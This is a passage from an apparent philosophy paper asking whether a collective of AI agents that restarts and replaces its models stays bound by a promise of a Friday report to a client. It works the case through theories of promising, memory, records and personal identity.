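Scanlon also discusses a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. The friend's new promise creates no expectation and so, it seems, no obligation. By the same reasoning, the planner's message would have bound nobody if the client had learned that these agents often start again from nothing and had therefore expected nothing. But it would be strange if a promisor could avoid obligations by being known as unreliable.

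### Powers and joint commitments

Joseph Raz holds that people can oblige themselves by saying so, as they appear to. In his view, people and institutions have normative powers, which let them create or remove duties by acts intended to do so, and they have these powers because having them is valuable. A promise gives the promisor a reason to perform and an "exclusionary" reason to disregard most considerations against performing. If another customer offers double the fee for the same hours on Wednesday, the promisor should not even weigh the offer against the client's report.

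Defenders of this approach disagree about why the power is valuable. Raz says that it gives people more control over their lives and helps them cooperate. Seana Shiffrin says that people need it to have close relationships on terms of equal respect. David Owens thinks its value lies in what it gives the promisee. Someone you have promised a lift wants the authority to decide whether you drive them home, as well as the knowledge that you will.

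Shiffrin's explanation seems to require a promisor with a life or relationships of its own, as does Raz's explanation of promises by individuals. Raz adds that the power to promise has a somewhat different value when an institution holds it, which leaves some room for a collective. Owens's explanation seems to suit AI agents better, because the client may want authority over the report whether or not the promisor is human. But Owens still requires the promisor to exercise the power, by communicating an intention to oblige itself by that very communication.

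Liberman objects that people often promise without any such intention. When she borrows her brother's baseball glove and promises to look after it, she may intend only to reassure him, while recognising that she will now have an obligation. A more basic difficulty is that showing a power would be valuable does not show that anyone has it, since there are many powers worth having that nobody has.

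Gilbert treats a promise as a joint commitment of promisor and promisee to a plan on which the promisor acts. Her argument, as Norris (2022) presents it in *On the Ontology of Promises and Promissory Obligations*, rests on two observations. First, once people agree that someone made a promise, they no longer ask whether that person has an obligation. This should hold even for a promise to do something wicked, so the obligation cannot simply be a moral requirement. Second, only the promisee has the special standing to demand performance, whereas a general moral principle would give that standing to every member of the moral community. A joint commitment binds the parties whatever its content and gives them a standing that outsiders lack.

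If Gilbert is right, the client and the promisor became jointly committed on Monday, and each must do what it can to help carry out the plan. The client might have to send the accounts the analyst asks for.

Under the ordinary rule for joint commitments, a promisee could not cancel a promise alone, which Norris finds implausible. Gilbert can say that the parties understand from the start that the promisee may do so, but Norris thinks such an obvious feature of promising should not need a special provision. He also argues that joint commitments are too weak to be promises, using two cases from Brendan de Kenessey. On one Saturday, Jay and Dee agree to go for a walk, and Jay later cancels because he has writing to finish. On another, Dee agrees to a walk, then remembers Jay's habit of cancelling and makes him promise to come. Cancelling is worse the second time, even though the two were jointly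 committed to walking on both occasions. Gilbert could reply that the promise added a second joint commitment, specifically about Jay's conduct. Jay would then have two commitments to break, but this would not obviously explain why breaking the second is so much worse.

### The resolution that a promise expresses

Liberman's own theory starts from the state of mind that a promise conveys. If someone tells a friend that they mean to come to tonight's show but may drop the plan for a better offer, they have stated an intention but not made a promise. A promise must therefore express something firmer, which Liberman calls a resolution, an intention especially resistant to temptation, laziness and better offers. The resolution in a promise also depends on the promisee's acceptance.

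Resolutions already commit the people who make them. Someone who eats pizza every day might resolve to try a Thai restaurant to broaden their tastes, then get pizza anyway because the menu is familiar. Eating pizza is rational, but this person has undermined their own plan. If the resolution depended on someone else's acceptance, a person who abandons it also fails to take the other's interests seriously. Liberman thinks this makes the obligation moral and owed to that other person.

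Finally, she argues that anyone who publicly conveys a state of mind must act as that state requires, whether or not they are in it. A student who apologises for using his phone in class commits himself to putting it away in future, even if he apologised only to protect his grade. People cannot read minds, so they could hardly deal with one another if they could not take such statements at face value.

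This would help the client, who cannot inspect the planner's mind. If the message conveyed a resolution, it would not matter whether the planner had one. But Liberman still thinks that a promisor must recognise that it is making a promise. She also traces the rational demand to keep resolutions to the needs of agents who pursue difficult goals over a long time. Monday's planner, which restarts on Tuesday, is not much like such an agent, but a collective with stable aims would be more like one.

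Liberman accepts that a theory this broad explains only a weak obligation. Suppose one stranger on a delayed plane promises another to write a bad review of the airline. The other will never know whether the review appeared, and the review would make no difference to anyone. Liberman thinks the promisor still has a slight obligation to write it. She thinks weightier promises get most of their force from expectations, fairness and the avoidance of harm. She offers apology, forgiveness and assertion as evidence for the last step of her argument, but acknowledges she has not fully defended it.

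### What the promisor has to do

| Explanation | When promising | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Social practice (Hume, Rawls) | Use the practice voluntarily; for Rawls, also have accepted its benefits | Follow its rule unless an accepted excuse applies |
| Expectation (Scanlon) | Knowingly and openly assure the promisee | Perform, unless the promisee consents otherwise or there is a special justification |
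| Normative power (Raz, Owens, Shiffrin) | Communicate an intention to take on an obligation by doing so | Perform; for Raz, also disregard most reasons against performing |
| Joint commitment (Gilbert) | Express readiness for a commitment with the promisee, who does the same | Help carry out the plan until it is fulfilled or properly cancelled |
| Expressed resolution (Liberman) | Knowingly convey a resolution that depends on acceptance | Act as the resolution requires, whether or not it was sincere |

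The explanations differ much more about how a promise is made than about what follows from it. Under all of them, the promisor must keep the promise in ordinary cases, but they leave open exactly what counts as keeping it and what the promisor still owes after a missed deadline.

Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, interpret a promise by its point, which is the reason the promisor communicates, often without stating it, for doing the thing for the promisee's sake. In their view, the promise strengthens that reason and protects it from competing ones. Suppose Alice and Brandon agree that a drink together would be nice, and she tells him she will be at the pub at eight. She breaks her promise if she arrives at eight and leaves a minute later. If Eve promises to wear a red jacket so that Joel can spot her at a rally, she may wear an equally bright yellow coat instead, provided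 she tells him in time.

Suppose the planner had written that the client would have the report on Friday, in time for a board meeting on Monday. A file the client could not open would not satisfy that promise, even if it arrived on Friday. If the board cancelled the meeting and the client had no other use for the report, the obligation would lapse. If the agents missed the deadline, whoever made the promise, whether the agents or someone else, would still have to deliver over the weekend, because the client would still need the report for Monday. Riedener and Schwind give the similar example of a father who has promised his children not to smoke and gives in at a party. He owes them an apology, and he must still not smoke the next day. Someone who had only a task list that said "report, Friday" could not work out what the promise required in any of these cases.

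### Searle's conditions

John Searle approached promising as a speech act, something a person does by saying something. Searle (1965), in *What is a Speech Act?*, lists nine conditions under which a speaker S sincerely promises something to a hearer H:

1. Both know the language and are conscious of what they are doing, and neither threats, jokes nor play-acting interfere.
2. S expresses a definite content.
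3. That content is a future act of S.
4. H would prefer S to do it, and S believes this.
5. It is not obvious to both that S will do it in the normal course of events.
6. S intends to do it.
7. S intends the utterance to place S under an obligation to do it.
8. S intends H to recognise the intentions in 6 and 7 by recognising what such a sentence conventionally means.
9. The rules of the language make the sentence one that speakers use correctly and sincerely only when the other conditions hold.

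An insincere promise is still a promise, so Searle replaces his sixth condition, that the speaker intends to act, with one on which the speaker takes responsibility for intending to act, whether or not the speaker has that intention. This is why it sounds absurd to say "I promise to come but I do not intend to."

Some of the conditions are easy to check against Monday's message. The client wanted the report, the sentence was in ordinary English, and delivery was in doubt without a promise. If both sides had known that a scheduler already sent the client such a report every Friday, the message would have had little point.

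Searle's seventh condition, that the speaker intends to take on an obligation, is the difficult one. He says that a speaker who can show he lacked this intention can show that he made no promise. His example is Dickens's Mr Pickwick, whose landlady wrongly thought he had offered to marry her. Most people would find this hard to show after a plain "I promise", but it might be easy for a language model, if it has no such intentions at all. The client would then have received a misleading message but not a promise. Singh's account gives a different answer, because it holds that the message creates a commitment whatever the debtor believes. Liberman's account may also differ from Searle's, since it requires a promisor to know that it is promising but not to intend to oblige itself.

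Searle leaves ability to perform off his list because he thinks that anyone who intends to do something must believe they can. A sincere speaker can be wrong about that, however, and Mendoza objects in *Reply to John Searle's Conjunctive Conditions for Non-defective Promising* that the sincerity condition does not guarantee that the speaker can carry out the act. Searle and Vanderveken (1985) handle this problem better in *Introduction to the theory of speech acts*. They separate acts that fail altogether from acts that succeed but are defective, and they treat ability as something a promisor presupposes. One cannot consistently make a promise while denying that one can keep it. If the presupposition is false, the speaker may still have made a promise, though a defective one.

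Building on the requirement of ability, Tang and colleagues call an agent's promise empty if nothing in its tools or its runtime, the software that starts and stops it, can carry the promise out. One can often check this on the day the promise is made, without waiting for the deadline. Whether the promise in Monday's message is empty depends on who made it. The run of the planner that wrote the message would end on Tuesday and could do nothing on Friday. The collective could deliver the report if its software kept running, its members had the right tools and someone or something started them in time. The operator could also have its own staff write the report.

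### Promising for a group

Under Searle's third condition, a speaker cannot promise that someone else will do something, but can promise to see that they do it. If the planner was promising only for itself, "we will deliver" could mean only that it would see that the others delivered. If it was speaking for the collective, K, then K made the promise and delivery was K's own future act.

The planner needed authority to speak for K. Searle and Vanderveken give excommunication as an example of an act that fails completely when the speaker lacks the institutional power to perform it. A promise made in a group's name is plausibly similar. If a stranger in the lobby tells the client that the firm will deliver on Friday, the firm has promised nothing, even if the stranger is sincere. The stranger may have promised to help, or may only have misled the client.

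Such authority could come from the members. Pettit's groups authorise a spokesperson or a procedure, and in Gilbert's non-basic cases people first accept together that one of them will decide. The authority could also come from the operator, who might instruct the planner to agree deadlines with clients. In that case Monday's message was within the planner's authority, and it was a promise by the operator if the operator had appointed the planner to speak for the company. Whether K also promised depends on whether the three agents form a group that can have its own spokesperson, and on whether the analyst and the checker had accepted the planner in that role. An operator can assign the planner a role without either condition being met.

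If the planner was told only to divide up the work and wrote to the client without being asked, the message was at most the planner's own promise. If the planner drafted the message and an employee of the operator read and sent it, the employee made the promise, presumably for the company. Tang and colleagues likewise do not count an email that an agent drafts for its user as the agent's own commitment.

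The client also had a role in making the promise binding. Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which the recipient can refuse. If the client is a company, someone must be able to accept on its behalf, though groups don't always need a single person to do this. Norris argues that a politician makes campaign promises to the voters as a group, and that the group accepts them by voting. Hallie Liberto has argued that a promisee must be able to accept a promise after the promisor has already become obliged. If so, a client who first opened Monday's message on Wednesday could still accept the promise in it, even though the agent that wrote the message had restarted in between.

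### A promise with nobody to keep it

On the strictest reading of Searle's conditions, the planner may not have made a promise, and without authority it certainly did not make one for the group. But the client still has a message that reads like a promise. Löhr (2025) thinks, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, that this leaves people with obligations they cannot assign to anyone.

Löhr argues that people can only describe what a chatbot produces with words such as "statement", "request" and "promise", which normally imply that someone owes something to someone in particular. If a chatbot writes "I promise that I will find a better recipe", a user who takes this as a promise therefore expects someone to be obliged to find one. The chatbot does not seem able to have such an obligation, and Löhr thinks that the company behind it often does not have it either. He imagines a future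 assistant, Alexa 2.0, which learns its owner's habits over about a year. It promises to buy a new product as soon as it goes on sale, but fails to do so. Amazon can check whether the program works as designed, but it cannot explain why the assistant failed to make this purchase, and it had told the owner to expect mistakes while the assistant learned. Löhr calls the result a speech act responsibility gap.

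He sees two ways out. One is to deny that chatbots really speak, so that there was never a promise to keep. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) defends a version of this denial, arguing that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations, that understanding other minds requires a causal theory of them, and that speech acts require an understanding of other minds. The first premise is hard to accept without qualification when agents can trace a fault in a program to its cause and repair it. The stronger models in Ahuja and colleagues' picture game also chose clues according to what their partner knew. One could reply that this is only skilful imitation, but the argument would then need an account of what real understanding adds.

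Löhr objects that the denial would leave people with no language for describing what chatbots do. He prefers to broaden the concept of responsibility so that it covers certain chatbots. A chatbot could then owe its user a better recipe, in a sense that philosophers have yet to work out. It can already produce an apology when the recipe is wrong. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, whom Löhr discusses, doubt that this is enough in the related case of assertion. A speaker who says something false loses credibility, which is bad for the speaker, but in their view nothing is good or bad for a chatbot, because it has no interests.

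Many philosophers think there is no gap to fill, because a machine's words should be attributed to someone else. Philip Nickel calls it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise and looks instead to persons or companies, though he allows that in some cases nobody may be responsible. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel treat a system's utterances as made on behalf of the engineers who designed it. Löhr agrees that this approach works for shopping. If someone orders chocolate through Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. He thinks the approach fails when the company's responsibilities differ from the chatbot's apparent obligations. If a still-learning Alexa says it will turn on the oven at six and does not, its owner has reason to complain that dinner is cold, but Amazon has not sold a defective product.

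The oven example depends heavily on the warning that the assistant would make mistakes while it learned. Without that warning, it is not clear why Amazon's inability to predict or control a particular sentence should matter so much. A firm cannot predict everything its sales staff will say either, but it can still be bound by a delivery date that one of them agrees with a customer, if it gave them the job of agreeing dates. The planner's message is closer to the order for chocolate than to the cold dinner, because the client wanted a commercial service and dealt with an agent that the company had put in place to arrange it. If the planner had authority to agree deadlines, the company can be held to the promise, whether or not the planner could promise anything itself.

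The same reply works much less well for the agreement about checking. If the planner and the checker were both speaking for the operator, then the operator merely agreed with itself on Monday to send nothing unchecked, and it could change its mind at any time. Anyone who thinks the checker could have its own complaint against the planner still has to explain how one agent can owe something to another.

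## Whether a collective that forgets is still bound

On Wednesday morning the planner, the analyst and the checker are running on the same models as on Monday, but all three have restarted, and none has any trace of the promise to the client or the agreement about checking. People don't usually think that forgetting a promise releases them from it. Someone who promises to help Stephanie move on Saturday and remembers only on Sunday has broken his promise, and he will probably call her to say so.

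### Obligation, knowledge and blame

He might still have a good excuse. If he had concussion, he had no way of knowing on Saturday that Stephanie was waiting, and nobody should blame him for staying at home. But whether he owed her the help is a separate question. Ordinary forgetting seems to affect only what he knew and whether he deserves blame. The main theories of promising don't list it among the ways an obligation ends. Rawls's rule comes closest, since it makes an exception for accepted excuses, and a society could in principle accept amnesia as one.

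Experiments have tested how people separate these matters when a promisor remembers the promise but cannot keep it. In one experiment, from *An Empirical Refutation of ‘Ought’ Implies ‘Can’* (Henne, Chituc and colleagues, 2016), Adams promises to meet Brown for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version his car breaks down on the way, and in another he decides he doesn't want lunch and stays at home until 11:45, so he cannot arrive by noon in either. When the car had broken down, 68% of participants denied that at 11:45 Adams still ought to meet Brown at noon. When he had stayed at home on purpose, 60% thought he still ought to, although they knew he couldn't.

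Buckwalter and Turri (2015) found even less concern with ability in *Inability and obligation in moral judgment*. They described a man who had promised to collect a friend from the airport but was physically unable to go, and 80% of participants chose the statement that he was obligated to go but not able to. Judgments of blame, however, depended heavily on ability. The two sets of results aren't fully consistent, perhaps because people hear "ought" as closer to blame than "obligated", and neither concerns forgetting. But people who think this man is bound to do something he physically can't do would presumably think the same of someone who had forgotten and could set off as soon as anyone reminded him.

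### The case for discharge

It still seems unfair to require something of an agent that cannot find out about the requirement. Sider (1995), in *Sorensen on Unknowable Obligations*, defends Access, the principle that an act is obligatory only if its agent can know that it is. Suppose someone presses a button with no way of knowing that this will destroy Greensboro. "I had no way of knowing" seems a good excuse. If it is, pressing the button doesn't seem wrong, and if it wasn't wrong, the person had no obligation not to press it. By the same reasoning, restarted agents that cannot discover Monday's promise do nothing wrong by spending the week on other work, so they have no obligation to write the report.

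The argument is weakest where it moves from having an excuse to having done nothing wrong, because the excuse may remove only the blame. Sider himself is more confident of a matching principle about blame than of Access, because he is unsure whether every wrong act is blameworthy.

Another argument for discharge relies on the view, held by Vranas (2018) in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, that agents have an obligation to do something only while they can do it. In his example, Paul promised his small daughter an apartment in Manhattan if she ever obtained a doctorate. Twenty years later she has the doctorate, but he has gambled away his fortune. Vranas thinks that Paul now has no obligation to buy the apartment, even though the inability is his own doing. Most of the people who judged Adams for staying at home would probably disagree.

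Vranas counts knowledge as part of ability. Someone who has forgotten the combination of a safe, and has no way to find it out, cannot open the safe without forcing it and so has no obligation to do so, even after promising to. Yet this person can dial any ten digits, including the right ones, and Vranas's principle is compatible with an obligation to dial those digits.

Whether this helps the restarted agents depends on what they lost on Tuesday. If they lost the client's accounts and address, they are as unable to perform as the owner of the safe. If they forgot only that they had promised, they still know how to write an audited report and could start as soon as someone mentioned that one was due. They would be unaware of the obligation but able to perform it, and they would be let off only under Access.

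Roy Sorensen, to whom Sider was replying, thinks Access makes obligations too easy to escape. An heir who suspects that his parents' will requires a gift to charity could burn the will unread and keep everything. *Access and Unknowable Obligations* adds an "epistemological Robinson", who cannot know that he has any moral obligations and so, if Access is true, has none. An agent with no memory between sessions would be in much the same position for every promise that came due after the session ended. It could never break such a promise, and an operator could put it in this position by turning off the logs.

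Sider replies that the heir does wrong when he burns the will. Until then he could have read it, so he was obliged both to give the money to the charity and not to burn the will. After he burns it, he owes the charity nothing. Similarly, an operator that deleted Monday's log to get rid of the promise would wrong the client when it deleted the log. If an accident destroys the will before the heir has read it, Sider thinks the heir owes nothing. This is harder to accept for a promise. The heir never promised anyone anything and never knew what the will required, whereas whoever made Monday's promise knew about it on Monday, and the client may have planned a week around it.

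Sorensen also suspects a regress. If the heir can stay ignorant of his duty not to burn the will, he needs a further duty not to stay ignorant of that duty, and so on. The philosopher Wieland has proposed a single duty to keep both the original obligation and this duty itself knowable. *Access and Unknowable Obligations* treats such a self-referring duty as suspicious and argues that it may itself be unknowable. Software has a fairly close equivalent in an instruction, included in every run, to log each promise, read the log before starting work and never remove this instruction. It works because someone outside the agents put it there and doesn't restart with them.

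Even if the agents owe nothing on Wednesday, they may owe something later. Vranas's principle implies that nobody can be obligated on Saturday to deliver a report by Friday, because that is no longer possible. The same is true of every missed deadline, yet people still think a late debtor owes something. The client may likewise be due an apology, redress or a late report. But a duty to repair normally follows a breach. If the obligation ended on Tuesday, the agents could not breach it on Friday, so anyone who accepts that it ended and still thinks the client deserves redress has to identify a breach earlier in the week.

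### Promising to leave a record

If a collective is to blame for forgetting a promise, the obvious reason is that it failed to write the promise down. Bernecker (2018), in *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting*, describes the usual view that people are responsible only for what they control and are aware of doing. Someone who forgets an appointment seems to fail both conditions. On what he calls the tracing account, they can still be to blame if they met the conditions earlier, when they neglected to write a reminder or keep a calendar. People who know they are bad at remembering birthdays should take extra steps, and if they don't, they are responsible for forgetting in roughly the way that someone who chose to get drunk is responsible for what they do while drunk.

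An agent that expects to restart on Tuesday is an extreme case of a bad memory, since it knows that it will forget everything. For such an agent, promising a report for Friday plausibly includes a second undertaking:

C(K, client, true, leave a record that Friday's members will read).

This undertaking doesn't need to be stated. Someone who promises to drive a friend to the airport has also undertaken to have petrol in the car. Riedener and Schwind interpret promises by their point, which supports the same conclusion, because a client that wants the report on Friday also needs the collective's members on Friday to know about the promise. The arguments for discharge barely apply to this undertaking, because it falls due before the restart, while the agents still know about it, and they can perform it in a few seconds if they have somewhere to write.

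A model often doesn't know that it will restart. Tang and colleagues observe that tests of whether agents later act on their intentions assume the agent is still running. A planner that assumes the same has no reason to write a note, and it can hardly have knowingly undertaken to write one. The operator knew about the restart, or should have, and let an agent with no lasting memory agree deadlines with clients. If the planner knew about the restart but had no tool for saving notes, it could have asked the client to send the message back on Wednesday; failing that, it should not have promised.

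An agent can also forget without restarting. When a conversation grows longer than a model can take in, the software usually replaces the older messages with a summary, which could omit a promise made earlier the same day. Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, points out that whatever writes the summary has to predict which details will matter later, and that no later query can recover what it leaves out.

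Bernecker thinks forgetting can be blameworthy even when it doesn't result from an earlier lapse. Forgetting a partner's birthday hurts even if the forgetter did everything one could reasonably expect, because the partner takes it as evidence that they don't matter enough to the forgetter. A restart provides no such evidence about the agents, since it erases everything regardless of what they cared about, though it may be evidence of the operator's priorities.

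### Memory and the identity of the promisor

The discussion so far has treated Wednesday's planner as the same agent as Monday's, only with its memory lost. On John Locke's account of personal identity, it may be someone else. For Locke, being the same person as someone in the past means being conscious of that person's actions as one's own, which later philosophers have usually understood as remembering them. If that is right, Wednesday's planner did not make the promise it has forgotten. Locke also concluded that people deserve no punishment for crimes they have forgotten. Parfit (1973) reports in *Later selves and moral principles* that Peter Geach considered this view "morally repugnant".

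Thomas Reid published the best-known objection to Locke's test in 1785. A schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy becomes an officer who captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. The officer becomes a general who remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is a contradiction. The usual repair accepts a chain of memories in place of a direct memory. In Parfit's terms, people who cannot remember a day long ago have no "connection" of memory with it, but they have "continuity" of memory if on every day since then they remembered the day before.

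The repair helps the general but not the planner. Without a record, the planner remembers nothing from the day before, so its chain breaks on Tuesday.

Parfit recognises connections besides memory, such as those between an intention and the act that carries it out, and between different expressions of a lasting character trait. He thinks that loss of memory alone does not cancel what people deserve for their crimes, and that changes of character seem more relevant. This might appear to favour the client, since a restarted planner has the same model and instructions and therefore much the same character.

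Menon makes this kind of sameness precise. Let B(A, t) be the probabilities of the various responses that agent A would give at time t to any given input. The agent is continuous between t and t′ if

D_KL(B(A, t) ‖ B(A, t′)) < ε,

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and ε is a small threshold. A planner that had forgotten a single promise could easily pass this test, because almost all its responses would be the same as before. It would fail only when the client asked about the report. A copy of the planner with the same instructions, working for a firm that had never heard of the client, could pass as well. Similar character therefore cannot show that Wednesday's planner made the promise, since many agents that had nothing to do with it have the same character.

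Parfit asks whether a later self with only weak connections to the promisor starts "with a clean slate". He thinks this is more plausible if, as he believes, identity consists in connections that come in degrees. Even a promise in the form "I, and all my later selves, shall help you" may bind only the present self, just as nobody can promise for someone else. But he doesn't think a clean slate follows. Perhaps it makes sense to believe that people inherit their parents' commitments, and if so, later selves could inherit commitments too. He also suspects that a change of view about identity would affect commitment less than desert, because commitment is more a matter of convention.

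Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if each self can bind only itself, nobody can sincerely make a long-term promise. Palmer, in *Parfit, the Reductionist View, and Moral Commitment*, adds that people ask for promises mainly so that the promiser will stay committed after changing. In his example, a rich patron stops a despairing artist from jumping off a bridge and builds the artist's career, and the artist promises to help if the patron is ever in need. Years later the artist is famous and the patron is living on the streets. Neither has much in common with his earlier self, but it would be repugnant for the artist to refuse to help. Palmer finds Parfit's view of identity largely convincing and still concludes that, for practical purposes, promises have to bind whole persons.

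The client has the same practical reason for wanting a promise that lasts, since one that expired on Tuesday would be useless for Friday. But Palmer's artist has one life that connects the bridge with the park, and it is much less clear what connects Monday's planner with Wednesday's. The client's need for someone to be bound does not show that anyone is. If the two planners share only a model and a role, the client should look for a promisor that did last from one day to the next.

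The collective is a better candidate for survival. Parfit explains the survival of persons by comparing it to that of nations, which consists in the continuity of things such as a people and a political system. There may be no definite answer to whether a nation survived an upheaval like the Norman Conquest, but a nation would survive a week in which everyone's memory failed. On Tuesday the collective K kept its models, roles and instructions, its rule for settling disagreements and its address for clients. A company whose entire staff forgot a contract over a weekend would still be a party to it.

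A looser collective would be less likely to survive a restart. If the agents had shared only Monday's conversation, Tuesday's restart would have left three separate agents and no K. The agreement about checking is more vulnerable than the promise to the client, because on Gilbert's theory the parties to the agreement are the three members. If Wednesday's planner is not the same agent as Monday's, one of those parties no longer exists, even though the collective does.

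### Records as a collective's memory

A company with a forgetful staff would normally find the contract in its files. Those files could be part of the company's memory or only a substitute for it. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, raises a similar question about individuals. In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere, looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers think that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it. They count the notebook as part of his memory because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what he finds. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this is necessary.

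Critics reply that Otto merely reads about the museum, as he might read a street sign. This objection is weaker against group memory, because a group has no brain of its own and can remember things only through its members or what they have written. A task list that the software shows to every member at every turn is also more constantly available than Otto's notebook.

Trust in the record is harder to arrange. Otto never wonders whether someone else wrote in his notebook, but an agent that trusted its records this way would be easy to deceive. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats memory, including the commitments in it, as part of an agent's continuing identity. It also requires the agent to weigh where each memory came from, because it should treat its own observations differently from an untrusted agent's claims. The collective could account for the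 source of entries by controlling who may write to the record, and its members could then trust the entries without checking each one.

Mark Burgess, in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, describes how memory outside agents works more generally. Ants lay trails, and people build roads and write books, which later agents find and rely on. Burgess's promise theory has no place for obligations, so it cannot settle what the collective owes, but it does show what a promise needs in order to reach Friday. In this theory something passes from one agent to another only where an offer overlaps with an acceptance:

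b∩ = b_offer ∩ b_accept.

Suppose a collective promises to finish a task by Friday and logs the whole promise, but its restarted members look up only the tasks due each day. They won't see the promise until Friday, when it may be too late to begin. A complete record can therefore fail as a memory, because nothing makes the members read the relevant part in time.

Under Burgess's theory, an agent also cannot promise on another's behalf, so if each run is a separate agent, Monday's planner could not have committed Wednesday's. But an agent can contain other agents and do what none of them could do alone, as a radio made of transistors produces sound. K as a whole could therefore promise a report, provided each member, including the restarted ones, accepts its part.

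Remembering a promise still differs from reading that one was made. *Why might animals remember?* mentions a proposal by Mahr and Csibra that memories of particular events let people represent and communicate the reasons for their beliefs. Someone who remembers promising can say "I was there" and may know that "audited" meant a check by an outside firm, which someone who finds only that word in a file has to guess. Burgess warns that stored text becomes a liability once no agent understands the context in which it was relevant.

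For language models, however, the difference is smaller than for people. Even on Monday afternoon, the planner had access to what it had written that morning only because the software sent it the text again. If the software resends the complete text on Wednesday, the same model computes its next reply from the same input it would have had without the restart. If the software sends only a summary or a one-line entry, the planner is in the position of someone reading a file.

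Records can also be wrong. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information from one task to the next, includes task ledgers and standing commitments in that information. It warns that an outdated or maliciously planted entry can determine an agent's action months later. Wei and colleagues cite research in which a memory system lost the record that a permission had been withdrawn, so the permission still appeared to be in force. A log could likewise keep a promise but lose the client's later message cancelling it.

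The record may be K's memory of its promises, but it is only evidence that K made them. If an intruder adds a line about a free audit for another customer, K doesn't owe that customer an audit, and K still owes the client's report even if the operator deletes the line about it. Otherwise anyone able to edit the file could create or cancel K's obligations.

### Four versions of Tuesday's restart

Suppose the software gives all three agents Monday's full log when they restart. K is still bound under every theory of promising, provided it was able to promise in the first place. For Scanlon and Gilbert, it is bound because the client still expects the report and has not agreed to go without it. On Raz's view, the agents should still disregard better offers. Liberman would hold them to the resolution that Monday's message conveyed, whether or not the restarted planner feels resolved. Since the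 agents have all the information they need, they would have no excuse for missing the deadline.

The log does less to settle whether the restarted planner is still bound by the agreement about checking. If it is the same party as before, it cannot drop the rule without the other two agreeing, but if it is a new party, it has only read about an agreement between others. The simplest remedy is for all three to post "agreed" again, which would create a new joint commitment if the first exchange created one.

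Suppose that only the client has kept Monday's message. The agents could still learn of the promise by asking, so even Access might not discharge them, depending on how hard an agent must try to find something out before it counts as unknowable. Although few people would expect a firm to ask every customer each morning whether it had promised them anything, an agent that has been told it restarts without records has some reason to ask the clients it is working for. If Access did discharge K on Tuesday, the obligation would presumably return when the client wrote, and it would be odd for K's obligation to depend on whether a message had arrived. It is simpler to say that K owed the report all week and learned of the obligation when the message came.

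When the client does write, the agents have to decide whether to believe it, because a copy of a message is easy to forge. They could ask the operator to look for the original in its sent mail. If the message is genuine but arrives on Friday afternoon, and the work takes two days, K can only deliver late and try to make up for the delay.

Burgess's theory places more of the responsibility on the client. Under his Downstream Principle, anyone who relies on a promise should plan for its failure, and a disappointed recipient can blame only its own policy. This is sensible advice, and a client that knows it is dealing with forgetful agents would be wise to send a reminder on Wednesday. On Gilbert's theory, the reminder might be part of the client's side of the commitment. But Burgess treats moral responsibility as a separate, human judgment, so his principle doesn't rule out a complaint by the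 client.

In the third version, no record remains anywhere, since the operator's logs are gone, the client's mailbox is empty, and the person who read the message has forgotten it. The theories begin to differ here. If Access is true, K owes nothing. Scanlon's principle would still bind K because forgetting is not consent, though the expectation that gave the obligation its point is gone. On Thomson's view, the client would have no complaint if it had made no plans around the report. For Gilbert, the parties have never agreed to cancel the commitment. On Liberman's theory, K might have the same slight obligation as the airline passenger who promised a stranger a bad review.

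Suppose a backup of the log then turns up on Saturday. It would be natural to write to the client, "We owed you a report yesterday", and strange to write that K had owed nothing until someone found the backup. This favours the view that the obligation existed all along, though nobody knew about it and it could not have affected what anyone did until the backup turned up. Nobody would be to blame unless someone had deliberately deleted the logs or carelessly failed to keep any.

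Finally, the client may itself be an AI collective that restarted on Tuesday. If it was buying the report for a company, the promisee is probably the company, which has not restarted. If it was acting for itself, we can doubt whether either original party still exists. Parfit thinks this problem is easier to solve for the promisee, because a promise can be addressed to "you, and all your later selves". K could similarly have promised the report to whichever agents would be running the client's account on Friday.

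If both collectives have kept full logs and the logs match, this case is hardly different from the first. If K's entry is for Friday and the client's is for Thursday, they would need a third copy or a new agreement, because no member on either side remembers which is right and neither log has more authority. If neither side has a record, no expectation remains, and neither collective could later remember the promise, as the forgetful human client might. On Gilbert's theory, they would still have a commitment that nobody had cancelled, if the parties to it still exist. On the expectation theory, a missing report would seem to let nobody down.

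Restoring a client from its logs can also produce more than one client. Palmer imagines a friend who leaves her money with him and then steps into a machine that makes a perfect replica of her elsewhere but slightly damages the woman who stepped in. Both women then ask for the money, and on Parfit's view the replica may have the better claim, because she is more like the friend who left it. If the client's operator started two copies of its collective from Monday's log, both might write to K on Friday. K promised only one report, but it could send the same file to both.

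## Whether the obligation survives the replacement of members

On Thursday the operator replaces the model in each of the three roles, so none of the models from Monday's conversation still works for the client. A city's citizens are also replaced over a lifetime, and philosophers have long asked whether a city must honour commitments made by its earlier citizens or rulers.

### Cities and their debts

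Aristotle, in *Politics*, describes people who refuse to fulfil a tyranny's contracts after a democracy has replaced it. They argue that the tyrant, not the city, made the contracts, because his government rested on force rather than the common good. Aristotle answers that some democracies also rest on force, so the argument would cancel their acts too. The client can give a similar answer if Thursday's planner writes that "the previous configuration" made the promise. By that reasoning, the new planner's own promises would lapse at the next update, so nobody should accept them.

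Aristotle then asks what makes a city the same city over time. He answers that it is chiefly the constitution, even if the inhabitants are entirely different. Similarly, the same performers can form a tragic chorus and then a comic one, and he counts those as two choruses. He gives less weight to the continuity of the population, though one might call a city the same while its citizens die and are born, as people call a river the same while its water flows away. He leaves open whether a city should keep its engagements after its form of government changes, calling that "quite another question".

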